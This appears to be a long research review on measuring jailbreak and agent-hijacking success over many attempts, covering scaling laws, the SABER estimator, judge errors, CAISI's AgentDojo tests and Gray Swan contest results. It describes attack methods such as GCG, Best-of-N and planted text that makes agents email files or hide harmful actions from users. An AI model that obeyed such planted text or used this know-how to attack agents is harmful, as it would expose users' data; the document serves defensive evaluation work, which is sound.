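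Without adversarial text, most AdvBench requests had a p close to zero on Llama 3.2 3B. With the GCG text, the safest requests had a p of about 10%, and the failure rate fell much faster than a power law. Both μ and ν tended to rise as the attacks became stronger. An OpenAI model that the paper lists as GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to a power law even under attack. Halder and colleagues conclude that the curve's shape depends on the attack's strength relative to the model's safety training.

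The experiments are consistent with the theory but do not rule out other explanations. The largest N was 128, so the data cover only about two tenfold increases. The software could not resolve failure rates below about 0.1%, and the curves for the strongest attacks flatten artificially near that level. With 520 requests, a failure rate of 0.2% is about one request, so the steepest part of a curve may depend on very few requests. The fitting method also cannot identify the cause of a bend, because it only chooses the values of μ and ν that best match the curve. Any curve that bends downwards more than a power law will tend to give a positive μ.

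The researchers also acknowledge that their repeated-sampling tests can't show how the training method affects vulnerability, because the tests mostly cover open models whose developers trained them in different ways. They add that they didn't examine how additional defences would change the results.

### An exponent that keeps rising

Biroli disputes both the power law and the explanation for the change to exponential growth. Biroli argues that the logarithm of p follows a normal distribution across requests, so p is *log-normal*. As p approaches zero, a log-normal density falls faster than any power of p, so it contains far fewer nearly impossible requests than a Beta distribution with the same spread of ordinary ones. It therefore does not meet the theorem's condition, and the exponent never converges to a fixed value.

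For example, suppose the median p is 1%, and the natural logarithm of p has a standard deviation of 2. The share of requests with p below 1/N is a rough estimate of the failure rate. That share is 50% at N = 100, 12% at 1,000, 1.1% at 10,000 and 0.03% at 100,000. Each tenfold increase in N divides the share by a larger number, first 4, then about 12, then about 39. Under a power law, that number would stay the same.

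The *local exponent* measures how steeply the failure rate is falling at a particular N. In Biroli's model, this exponent eventually grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, but it grows more slowly when p varies more widely. So a wide spread in p helps the attacker at first, because more requests are easy, but helps the defender later, because more are very hard.

Some rise in the local exponent is normal even when the limit is a true power law. For the Beta distribution with α = 0.4 and β = 4, it is about 0.28 at 10 attempts and 0.38 at 100, and it then levels off at 0.40. The two accounts differ in whether the exponent levels off. Biroli measured it on Qwen2.5 7B with two different judges:

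| | 30 attempts | 100 | 300 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured, lenient judge (Granite) | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Measured, stricter judge (HarmBench) | 0.13 | 0.24 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Log-normal model, stricter judge | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

A power law of the kind Hughes and colleagues used, fitted to the first 100 attempts, would give a local exponent between 0.13 and 0.28 over the whole range. The measured exponent keeps rising well above 0.28. No single request accounted for more than half of the remaining failures at these values of N, so the rise is not due to one unusual request.

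The log-normal model also predicted later results better. Biroli fitted it to the first 100 variations of each request, using the stricter judge. Its predictions of the failure rate up to 10,000 attempts were wrong by about 7% on average, while a Beta distribution was typically wrong by a factor of 1.7 and a power law by a factor of 1.6. If the exponent does keep rising, power-law forecasts will tend to underestimate how often attackers succeed at large N.

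### Can a finite test set explain the change?

Biroli explains exponential growth by the finite size of the test set. One request in any test set is the hardest, and if its chance of success on each attempt, p_min, is above zero, its failures will eventually be the only ones left. The average failure rate across P requests is then about (1 − p_min)^N / P after N attempts, which falls exponentially with N. This happens at any finite P, even if the requests come from a population with no minimum p.

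On Qwen2.5 3B with the lenient judge, the hardest of 400 requests began to dominate the curve after about 100 attempts, and the local exponent jumped from about 2 to about 100. Biroli repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests. Each subset followed the curve for the whole population until its own hardest request dominated, which happened later in larger subsets. A finite test set should produce this pattern. If the population had a true minimum p, the change would not keep moving to larger N as the subsets grew.

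The judge's mistakes complicate this result. Biroli labelled 500 of the 3B model's answers by hand and estimated that 14% of the answers the lenient judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% for the stricter judge. On the 20 hardest requests, 2 of 97 answers that only the lenient judge flagged were harmful. So the apparent successes that ended the curve on this model were nearly all errors. With the stricter judge, the exponential phase did not appear within 10,000 attempts, and the log-normal model predicts it at about 20,000.

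A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers can therefore create an apparent minimum p of about 1%, and an exponential curve after about 100 attempts, even if the model has no minimum. The same problem could affect Halder and colleagues' results. They found that their Mistral judge and GPT-4 gave similar overall success rates on two commercial models, but this is only weak evidence that the judge is accurate on the hardest requests.

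Biroli's evidence is also limited. The five models tested have 3 to 9 billion parameters, and only two, both from the Qwen family, received 10,000 attempts per request. Most of the data come from the same 400 AdvBench requests. The main attack added random noise to the numbers that represent the input inside the model, which requires access to the model's files. A smaller test, with 100 requests on one model, used random changes to the text like those of Hughes and colleagues, and its results were also consistent with a log-normal p.

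A second set of 200 requests came from HarmBench. Under the stricter judge, the attack never succeeded on 86 of them in 1,950 attempts, and the log-normal, Beta and power-law predictions were about equally accurate. Under the lenient judge, the log-normal model was the most accurate.

Biroli also says that the model doesn't describe attacks such as GCG and AutoDAN, which search for effective text instead of varying it at random. Halder and colleagues used those attacks, so the finite-set explanation has passed a direct test only on Biroli's own data. Biroli describes the earlier result only as consistent with the explanation.

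### What would decide between them

The disagreement over exponential growth is about whether p_min stays above zero as the test set grows. Researchers could check this by applying Biroli's subset test to the data of Halder and colleagues. If the curve bends at the same N for 65, 130, 260 and 520 requests, the attack has probably raised p on every request to at least a fixed minimum above zero. If the bend moves to larger N as requests are added, the size of the test set is the better explanation. Researchers would also need to check the flagged answers on the hardest requests, because a judge with a constant error rate would also keep the bend at the same N.

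Both explanations may be right for different attacks. A long adversarial text that gives even the hardest request a 10% chance of success per attempt could produce exponential growth within a few dozen attempts. Small random changes may leave some requests with a chance so low that no experiment has measured it. To test this, researchers would have to run both kinds of attack on the same models and requests, with thousands of attempts per request.

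Choosing between a fixed exponent and a rising one will be harder. The two predictions differ most when the failure rate is very low, but at a failure rate of 0.1%, a set of 400 requests has on average less than one that is still unsuccessful. Having ten left would require 10,000 requests. The attacker would also have to try each request enough times to measure values of p far below one in 10,000.

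The published results for commercial models don't settle the question. On GPT-4o mini, the exponent for −log(ASR) rises from about 0.44 between 100 and 1,000 attempts to about 0.50 between 1,000 and 10,000. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, it falls slightly, from about 0.26 to 0.24. With only 159 requests, and some successes missing because of how reviewers checked the answers, differences this small are weak evidence for either account.

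## Estimating an attacker's success after many attempts

A defender who wants to know ASR@1,000 could make 1,000 attempts at every request in a test set. For the 159 HarmBench requests in the earlier experiments, that means 159,000 calls to the model and as many to the judge. Most tests are much smaller, so the defender has to estimate the rate. Estimating ASR@N is straightforward if the test includes at least N attempts per request. With fewer, the defender has to extrapolate, and the estimate depends on assumptions about the requests for which every attempt failed.

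### Tests with at least N attempts per request

Suppose a defender sends one request M times and the judge finds k harmful answers. Using k/M as the value of p and calculating 1 − (1 − k/M)^N will, on average, underestimate the attacker's chance of succeeding within N attempts. The chance that all N attempts fail, (1 − p)^N, is a convex function of p, so underestimating p raises the calculated chance of failure by more than overestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

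A better method treats the M results as a pool of smaller attacks. There are C(M, N) ways to pick N results from the pool, and C(M − k, N) of those selections contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N).

With 3 successes in 100 draws and N = 10, the ratio is (90 × 89 × 88) / (100 × 99 × 98), or 0.727, so the estimate is 27%, compared with 26% from the obvious method. If the draws are independent, any ten of them are a fair sample of a ten-attempt attack, and the formula averages over all such samples. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the test would equal the true probability. Averaging the estimates for all requests in the test set gives an unbiased estimate of ASR@N.

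Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, trace the formula to HumanEval, a test for models that write code, where the same quantity is called pass@k. They point out that the formula works only if M is at least N. It also becomes noisy as N approaches M. When N equals M, the estimate for a request is 100% if any draw succeeded and 0% if none did. For a request with a p of 1% and 100 draws, their variance formulas give a standard deviation of 1 percentage point at N = 1 and 48 points at N = 100. Averaging over 159 such requests would reduce the 48 points to about 4.

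When N is larger than M, the results for a single request are very weak evidence of an attacker's chance of success in N attempts. If 100 attempts all fail, p could plausibly be anything from zero to 3%, because 100 failures in a row would still happen about 5% of the time if p were 3%. Over 1,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success could then be anything from zero to nearly 100%.

### SABER

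In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) pool the results from all the requests. Their method, SABER, starts by making M attempts at each request and counting the successes.

The second step is to fit a Beta distribution to the values of p across requests. For given α and β, the probability of seeing k successes in M attempts at a request is

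C(M, k) × B(k + α, M − k + β) / B(α, β),

and SABER chooses the α and β that make the whole set of counts most probable. A request with no successes in 100 attempts thus counts as evidence that p is small, but the method does not set p to zero.

The last step is the extrapolation. Under a Beta distribution, the failure rate falls approximately as N^(−α) (the previous section gives the derivation), so SABER starts from the measured ASR@M and shrinks what is left:

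ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@M) × (M/N)^α.

Suppose an attack has succeeded on 75% of requests after 100 attempts at each, and α is 0.37. Increasing the attempts to 1,000 should divide the 25% of requests that still fail by 10^0.37, or about 2.3. That leaves about 11%, for an ASR@1,000 of about 89%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on the 159 HarmBench requests with three attacks: the random text changes of Hughes and colleagues, a model called ADV-LLM that writes adversarial text to attach to a request, and a model called Jailbreak-R1 that rewrites the request. The targets were GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.1 8B, and two judges graded the answers, giving twelve combinations of attack, target and judge. The researchers made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then used SABER to estimate ASR@1,000 from a random 100 of them. They repeated this five times. The baseline treated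 k/M as the exact value of p. The table shows the results with HarmBench's judge model.

| Attack | Target | Measured ASR@1,000 | Baseline forecast | SABER forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1 mini | 75.2% | 63.4% | 74.3% |
| Random text changes | GPT-4.1 mini | 92.6% | 77.2% | 89.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1 mini | 99.97% | 97.5% | 99.7% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
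| Random text changes | Llama 3.1 8B | 97.6% | 81.1% | 96.4% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 98.7% | 86.5% | 96.4% |

Across all twelve combinations, SABER's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points and the baseline's by 12.04. The introduction to the February 2026 version of the paper gives SABER's average error as 1.25, and a later passage gives 1.8, but the twelve results average 1.66. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that a request with no success in 100 attempts will never succeed. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the twelve combinations, by as much as 6 points, which could falsely reassure a defender.

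More data made the forecast somewhat more accurate. The average error was 2.3 points with 50 attempts per request and 1.3 points with 200. When the total was limited to about 800 attempts, ten attempts at each of 80 requests gave a slightly better forecast than twenty at each of 40 or five at each of 159.

Kazdan and colleagues had published a similar method a few months earlier. They also fit a Beta distribution to the raw counts, but they direct further attempts to the requests with the fewest successes, because those requests determine the success rate at large N. Their forecasts came closer to the measured rates than two older methods did on jailbreaking, mathematics and programming data. One of these older methods fits a straight line to the logarithm of the success rate, and it often predicted rates above 100%. The curve used by Hughes and colleagues can't predict rates above 100%,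 because it fits a line to a different quantity. But Kazdan and colleagues make another criticism that applies to both the straight-line method and Hughes and colleagues' curve. The success rates at 10, 20 and 50 attempts all come from the same draws, so a regression that treats them as separate observations will appear more certain than it should.

### Rankings that reverse

A test with one attempt per request can rank an attack above another that succeeds more often over many attempts. On GPT-4.1 mini, Feng and colleagues found that ADV-LLM had a higher success rate than random text changes after one attempt, but a lower one by the fifteenth. By 1,000 attempts, the rate was 75% for ADV-LLM and 93% for random text changes.

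The fitted distributions explain the reversal. They imply a one-attempt success rate of about 27% for ADV-LLM, with an α of 0.16, and about 15% for random changes, with an α of 0.37. ADV-LLM worked often on some requests and almost never on many others, so each tenfold increase in attempts divided its failure rate by only about 1.4, compared with 2.3 for random changes. A defender who fixed only the weakness that looked worse at one attempt would have left in place the one more useful to a persistent attacker.

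### When the forecast fails

SABER assumes that each request has a fixed probability p of success per attempt and that attempts are independent. An attack that learns from earlier refusals breaks this assumption, because its later attempts may have a higher p than its first. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method for the same reason.

Attempts also aren't independent when they are copies of one another. In an appendix, Monteuuis and colleagues report sending 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Anthropic models at temperature 0. The outputs matched exactly in 98.5% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If a model behaves like Haiku did, ten refusals to the same prompt at temperature 0 provide little more evidence than one, and a defender who counts them as ten independent failures will be far too confident.

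A test has to vary its attempts in the same way as the attack it represents, or its estimate can be wrong. Suppose one in ten random variations of a request always succeeds and the others always fail. A defender tries ten variations ten times each, and one of them works. From these 10 successes in 100 attempts, the unbiased formula estimates a 67% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. This is about right for an attacker who sends a new variation every time, whose true chance is 65%. But an attacker who picks one variation at random and sends it ten times has only a 10% chance, as does an automatic retry that repeats the same planted text.

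The forecasts also assume a Beta distribution. In a statistical check, the data were compatible with it in nine of the twelve combinations. Two failed clearly, although their forecasts were still within 2.3 points. The remaining combination was borderline and produced the 6-point error. The test also stopped at 1,000 attempts. Biroli's results give a reason for caution about longer forecasts, since a Beta fit on a small open-weight model typically misjudged the failure rate by a factor of 1.7 at up to 10,000 attempts.

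A Beta distribution also implies that every request will succeed eventually. If a filter blocks a share π of requests every time, ASR@N can never rise above 1 − π. Feng and colleagues show how to add these always-blocked requests to the model, but you can't tell from a small test how many there are, because after 100 failures a request with a p of zero looks the same as one with a p of one in 100,000.

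Finally, the fit describes only the requests, attack, model and judge in the test. When Feng and colleagues fitted SABER to 80 of the requests instead of 159, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it was 2.9. So a modest sample of HarmBench requests can represent HarmBench, but real attackers may want quite different things. For example, if α is 0.4 and β is 4 for the test set, the ASR@1,000 is 89%. If α is 0.2 for the requests that attackers actually make, with β unchanged, the rate is 68%. The test set could just as easily underestimate the real rate, and no statistical check on it would detect either error.

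### Errors by the judge

A judge's false positives accumulate over attempts. Even if a judge wrongly marks only 0.1% of harmless answers as successful attacks, it has a 63% chance of making that mistake at least once in 1,000 harmless answers.

A judge that misses successful attacks distorts the estimate much less than one that wrongly flags harmless answers. If p is the true chance of success per attempt, s the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags, the measured chance per attempt is sp + f(1 − p). When p is 0.01%, the true chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 9.5%. If the judge catches every harmful answer but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, the measured chance is 67%. If it flags no harmless answers but catches only 90% of harmful ones, the measured chance is 8.6%. The judge's mistakes affect the measured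 rate more for harder requests, and forecasts for large numbers of attempts depend mainly on the hardest requests.

Measured error rates are often far above 0.1%. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on models that accept speech, compares a judge with human labels on 500 answers. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers as unsafe, or 14%, and missed 3 of the 186 unsafe ones. In all 43 cases the model had refused and then discussed the subject harmlessly, for example by explaining the danger. Such errors depend on how a model phrases its refusals, so they will cluster on particular models and requests. In the human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge likewise labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant answers as refusals.

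Judges can also err towards missing harm. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), experts checked 270 answers and found that the judge missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 132 clear cases, drawn from a sample weighted towards answers on which judges disagreed. GPT-4o matched the human label on 103 cases, and Llama Guard, a model built to detect harmful content, matched it on 102.

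*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these audits. It collected human labels for 6,642 answers that four open-weight models gave under five kinds of attack. One judge had already flagged every answer as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. These were hard cases, because the first judge had screened out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The result still matters for repeated attacks, where a single flagged answer counts as a success.

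The paper gives conflicting figures for how many flagged answers were really harmful. Its counts are 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless, but its percentages are 78% harmful and 22% harmless. The counts are more likely to be right, since the researchers also say that the least harmful rating was the most common. If so, only about a fifth of the first judge's flags were correct.

These errors affected Best-of-N jailbreaking most. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of the attacks, but it fell to the lowest when Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. This correction is rough because it treats each request as if it had produced one flagged answer, while a long attack may produce many. If a fifth of flags are correct and the errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten flagged answers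 is a real success. Schwinn and colleagues therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. Adding more judges helped less than one might expect, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Their findings affect any forecast that relies on an automated judge alone, though they don't overturn the results of Hughes and colleagues, who had people check the flagged answers. SABER's average error of 1.66 points measures how well it predicts a judge's verdicts, so SABER could be just as accurate at predicting the verdicts of a bad judge. For every attack and model that Feng and colleagues tested, HarmBench's judge gave a higher ASR@1,000 than GPT-4.1 mini did. The gap reached almost 10 points for random text changes on Llama 3.1 8B, several times SABER's error.

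### The case for requiring repeated success

Monteuuis and colleagues argue that published success rates are inflated because researchers count a jailbreak as successful after a single harmful verdict. They propose counting it only if all k evaluations return a harmful verdict. If each jailbreak has a chance p of a harmful verdict on each independent evaluation, the expected share that pass is the average of p^k across jailbreaks. As k grows, this measure falls toward the share of jailbreaks that never fail, whereas ASR@N rises with N.

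The experiments covered four attacks on five open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The attacks were best-of-N jailbreaking; PAIR and TAP, in which a second model refines the request; and Crescendo, which spreads the request over a conversation. Two versions of Llama Guard acted as judges. Raising k from 1 to 10 lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 points in all eleven configurations. PAIR's success rate, for example, fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks' ranking by success rate stayed the same.

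The drop disappeared in every configuration when Monteuuis and colleagues set the judge's temperature to 0, and they conclude that judge randomness caused all of it. Crescendo's rate with ten evaluations was 32% at a judge temperature of 1 and 86% at 0. The 12 to 24 points therefore measure how often a judge's verdict changes, and they do not show that the jailbreaks would fail if someone sent them to the model again.

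Requiring ten harmful verdicts to correct for a noisy judge can undercount successes. A judge that recognises a truly harmful answer 90% of the time, independently on each pass, will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time, so the measure would discard about two-thirds of the real successes. Setting the judge's temperature to 0 removes the randomness without this loss, but the judge can still be consistently wrong, which only a comparison with human labels will reveal.

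The size of the experiment is also unclear. The main text refers to 10 prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by 10 points, but the appendix calculates its confidence intervals from 1,000 prompts. Each prompt had five runs. For a measured rate of 80%, the 95% interval would be about 67% to 89% with 50 runs and 79% to 81% with 5,000. If there were only 10 prompts, even the wider interval is too narrow, because runs on the same prompt are not independent.

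The objection is sound as far as it concerns judges, because a success rate means little unless the researchers report the judge's temperature and how many verdicts they required. Whether a jailbreak must also work repeatedly depends on the attacker's goal.

### Which measure fits which threat

When an action is irreversible, an attacker needs only one success. If an agent sends a private file to an attacker, the harm is done even if the same text would have failed on the next nine runs. ASR@N is the right measure for these actions, because a measure that requires success on all k runs would miss nearly all of the danger. Planted text that works on 10% of runs has a 65% chance of working at least once in ten runs, but only a one in ten billion chance of working every time. A test can also check directly whether the file left the system, which avoids many of the judge's errors.

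An attacker who wants information needs a correct answer and has to recognise it as correct. Schwinn and colleagues counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if the content was wrong, and they cite earlier studies in which a large share of apparent jailbreaks produced invented or useless instructions. Suppose 1,000 attempts produce 20 compliant answers, of which 2 are correct. ASR@1,000 counts this as a success. An attacker who can easily check each answer will find a correct one, but an attacker who has to pick one at random has only a 10% chance of getting a correct one. For this threat, ASR@N is an upper limit on the attacker's success, provided the judge catches the harmful answers. A more informative test would have experts grade the answers for accuracy and report what share of the compliant ones were correct.

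The all-k measure suits attackers who need every attempt to work. Someone who shares a jailbreak wants it to work for each person who uses it, and a task with several steps may not allow a retry at any step. Monteuuis and colleagues are right that a prompt that works every time is more dangerous than one that worked once by luck. But the all-k measure can show this difference only if each of the k evaluations judges a new answer from the model, not the same answer again.

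A company with many users also needs to estimate the chance that anyone succeeds at any request. Feng and colleagues consider the case where each attempt targets a randomly chosen request. The chance of at least one success is then 1 − (1 − m)^N, where m is the average p and N is the total number of attempts by all users. If m is 0.1%, 10,000 attempts would produce about ten successes on average, and the chance of none is below 0.01%. The slow power law gives no protection here, because the easy requests keep producing successes however hard the others are.

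## Repeated attempts to hijack AI agents

In a jailbreak, the person who wants the harmful answer also sends the request, pays for it and reads the reply. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that someone else's agent reads, and may never learn what the agent did. The number of attempts therefore depends on how often agents read the text.

### Where an attacker's attempts come from

The most direct way to get more attempts is to send more messages or documents. An attacker can email one employee a hundred times, or a hundred employees once each. Each message costs the attacker almost nothing, and the user or the user's employer pays for the agent's run. But the attacker gets little feedback. If the attack is meant to make the agent send a file, the attacker knows it worked when the file arrives, but a failure usually looks the same as a message the agent hasn't read yet. The attacker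 can reword the next message but has to guess what went wrong with the last one.

An attacker only has to plant a malicious web page once, and each user's agent that reads it makes another attempt at the user's expense. With enough readers, even a low average success rate p produces some successes. The average reader's risk stays low, so this method suits attackers who don't care which users they hit. Again, the attacker sees only the successes that send something back.

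One agent may also read the same text repeatedly, for instance if it summarises a shared document every morning. Later readings take no extra effort from the attacker, who gets no feedback until an attempt succeeds. If p is 1% for that agent and document, a year of daily readings gives a 97% chance of at least one success. But if p is zero, rereading never helps, however vulnerable other agents are.

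Attackers with access to the same model can also practise by building a similar agent, attacking it thousands of times and studying every response. They pay for these runs but can use the results to improve the attack text. The victim's agent may then receive only the best version, so the victim's records might show a single attempt that took thousands of trials to prepare.

### The CAISI experiment

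The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, measured what happens when an attacker repeats an attack on an agent. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 post updated that December, describes tests on AgentDojo, a public test bed that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent comes across text planted to make it do something else, called the injection task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models on AgentDojo.

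CAISI chose five injection tasks of very different severity:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious program
- sending a stranger the user's two-factor login code
- sending personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand

On average, a single attempt succeeded 57% of the time. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose to 80%.

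That is a much smaller rise than the formula for a single p would give. If every attack had a 57% chance of success per attempt, the chance that all 25 attempts failed would be 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion, so the success rate would be almost 100%. The attacks must therefore have differed greatly in p. If four of the tasks had a p of about 71% and the fifth never succeeded, for example, the average would be 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25, which matches CAISI's figures. The real tasks may not have divided so neatly, because each task's average may combine easy and hard scenarios.

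Most of the cases that still failed after 25 attempts probably had a p of a few percent at most. An attack with a p of 10% has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, compared with 22% for an attack with a p of 1%.

The average also hides which tasks are dangerous. CAISI reports that the malicious program often ran, and that file theft seldom succeeded on a single attempt but would do much more harm than a stray email. Repetition matters most for rare, serious outcomes like file theft. A task with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in 25 attempts, while a task with a 90% chance gains almost nothing after the second attempt.

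In a separate test on the same model, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for better attack texts. They developed new attacks on some of the office tasks and tried them on others. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so an attacker doesn't need an exact copy of the victim's system to develop them.

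### What the public competitions measure

Much larger data sets come from contests in which people compete to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, March 2026) analyses a contest that the security company Gray Swan ran with UK AISI, CAISI and several AI developers. The contest's 464 participants targeted 13 models in about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 of them (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

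The agents used software tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and left no sign of it in its reply to the user. A program checked the action and a model graded the reply. Hijacks that the agent disclosed counted as failed attacks in these scenarios, so the published rates understate how often agents obeyed the attacker.

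These rates are not values of p for a repeated attack, mainly because the participants learned as they went and their attempts were therefore not independent. They saw each agent's response before writing the next attack, so a failure could give them an idea for a better one. They could also reuse a successful idea on another model or in another scenario, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. One template, with only small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and all 63 attacks based on it came from a single participant.

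The data also exclude plain resampling. Dziemian and colleagues removed identical texts aimed at the same model and scenario, so 20 runs of one text count as one attempt. Participants submitted about a quarter of their attempts for judging, and the rest counted as failures regardless of what the agent did.

On most models, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Independent attempts at a fixed set of targets would produce this pattern, but so could participants who improved while moving on to harder scenarios. On several models, the success rate rose somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which resampling alone would not cause. Someone may have found an effective method and reused it.

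The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show why the overall success rate is a poor basis for a forecast. Participants made about 12,000 attempts over 37 scenarios, an average of 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, they would have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios may have been much harder than others, or participants may have made most of their attempts on a few of them, and the overall rate doesn't show which explanation is right.

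A follow-up test comes closer to measuring the effect of resampling. Dziemian and colleagues collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran each one on every model, including the one it had originally worked on. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of the attacks worked again on the same model. But one rerun per attack can't show how much further attempts would help, because the same average could arise in different ways. If every attack had a 50% chance of working each time, five attempts would give a 97% chance of at least one success. If half the attacks always worked and the other half had succeeded only by luck, further attempts would add little.

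In the reruns, attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, succeeded on Opus 4.5. Practising on a free but weak model is therefore poor preparation for attacking a strong one.

Participants had advantages that most real attackers lack. They could read the whole conversation that preceded the planted text and knew exactly which action to aim for. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* nevertheless recommends such contests because participants, unlike a fixed set of attacks, adapt to their targets as real attackers do. Prizes encourage this adaptation. Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform in October 2026 with $300,000 in prize money (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

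In a larger contest in March and April 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded about 62,000 times, or 3.4% (Gray Swan, 2025). The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test* gives an average success rate of 12.7% for the same contest, which must be a different measure. Gray Swan then turned the best attacks into a benchmark. On a subset of the benchmark, success rates were between 20% and 60% after one query, depending on the model, and close to 100% for most models after ten. These rates are high partly because the benchmark contains only attacks the organisers selected for quality.

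In a more recent contest, held in November 2026, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the lowest and highest rates among 24 models. The summary in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* doesn't separate agent hijacking from other kinds of attack.

### Success rates by number of attempts

Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models, give prompt-injection results for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat quoted two results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* adds a result for ten attempts and attributes the figures to a Gray Swan benchmark. VentureBeat also gives results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, after up to 200 attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting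 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's July 2026 comparison of several companies' models on Gray Swan's benchmark for indirect prompt injection.

Gray Swan has since begun publishing such results itself. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cite figures from December 2026.

| Test | Model | Extra safeguards | 1 attempt | More attempts |
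|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark (Opus 4.5 card) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Not specified | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10, 63% at 100 |
| Coding (Opus 4.6 card) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 0% | 0% at 200 |
| Graphical interface, extended thinking (Opus 4.6 card) | Claude Opus 4.6 | Off | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.6 | On | – | 57.1% at 200 |
| Gray Swan indirect injection (July 2026) | Claude Opus 5 | Not specified | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 |
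| Same | Claude Mythos 5 | Not specified | – | 2.6% at 15 |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.8 | Not specified | 0.5% | 5.5% at 15 |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 5 | Not specified | – | 5.9% at 15 |
| Same | Muse Spark (Meta) | Not specified | – | 16.5% at 15 |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | Not specified | – | 20.0% at 15 |
| Same | GPT-5.5 | Not specified | – | 20.8% at 15 |
| Gray Swan tracker (December 2026) | Gemini 4 Argon | Not specified | – | 2.3% at 15 |
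| Same | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not specified | – | 2.5% at 15 |
| Same | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Not specified | – | 64.7% at 15 |
| Same | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Not specified | – | 94.3% at 15 |

Only figures from the same test are comparable. No attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in the coding test, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when it used a graphical interface. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 0.5% of the time on Gray Swan's benchmark and 7.03% of the time in a coding test with an adaptive attack tool, or 2.09% with safeguards on, according to VentureBeat. Even the July and December results may not be comparable, because Gray Swan's tracker now refers to version 2.0 of its benchmark.

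Like CAISI's results, these figures show that some scenarios are much harder than others. If p were 4.7% in every scenario of the Opus 4.5 test, the success rate would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 34% and 63%. A defender who stopped testing at ten attempts would have seen little of this gap.

On Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface, safeguards lowered attackers' success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Those percentages match 11/14 and 8/14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios, with the safeguards protecting three more of them. A test that small can show that the safeguards still failed often under repeated attack, but it can't measure precisely how much they helped.

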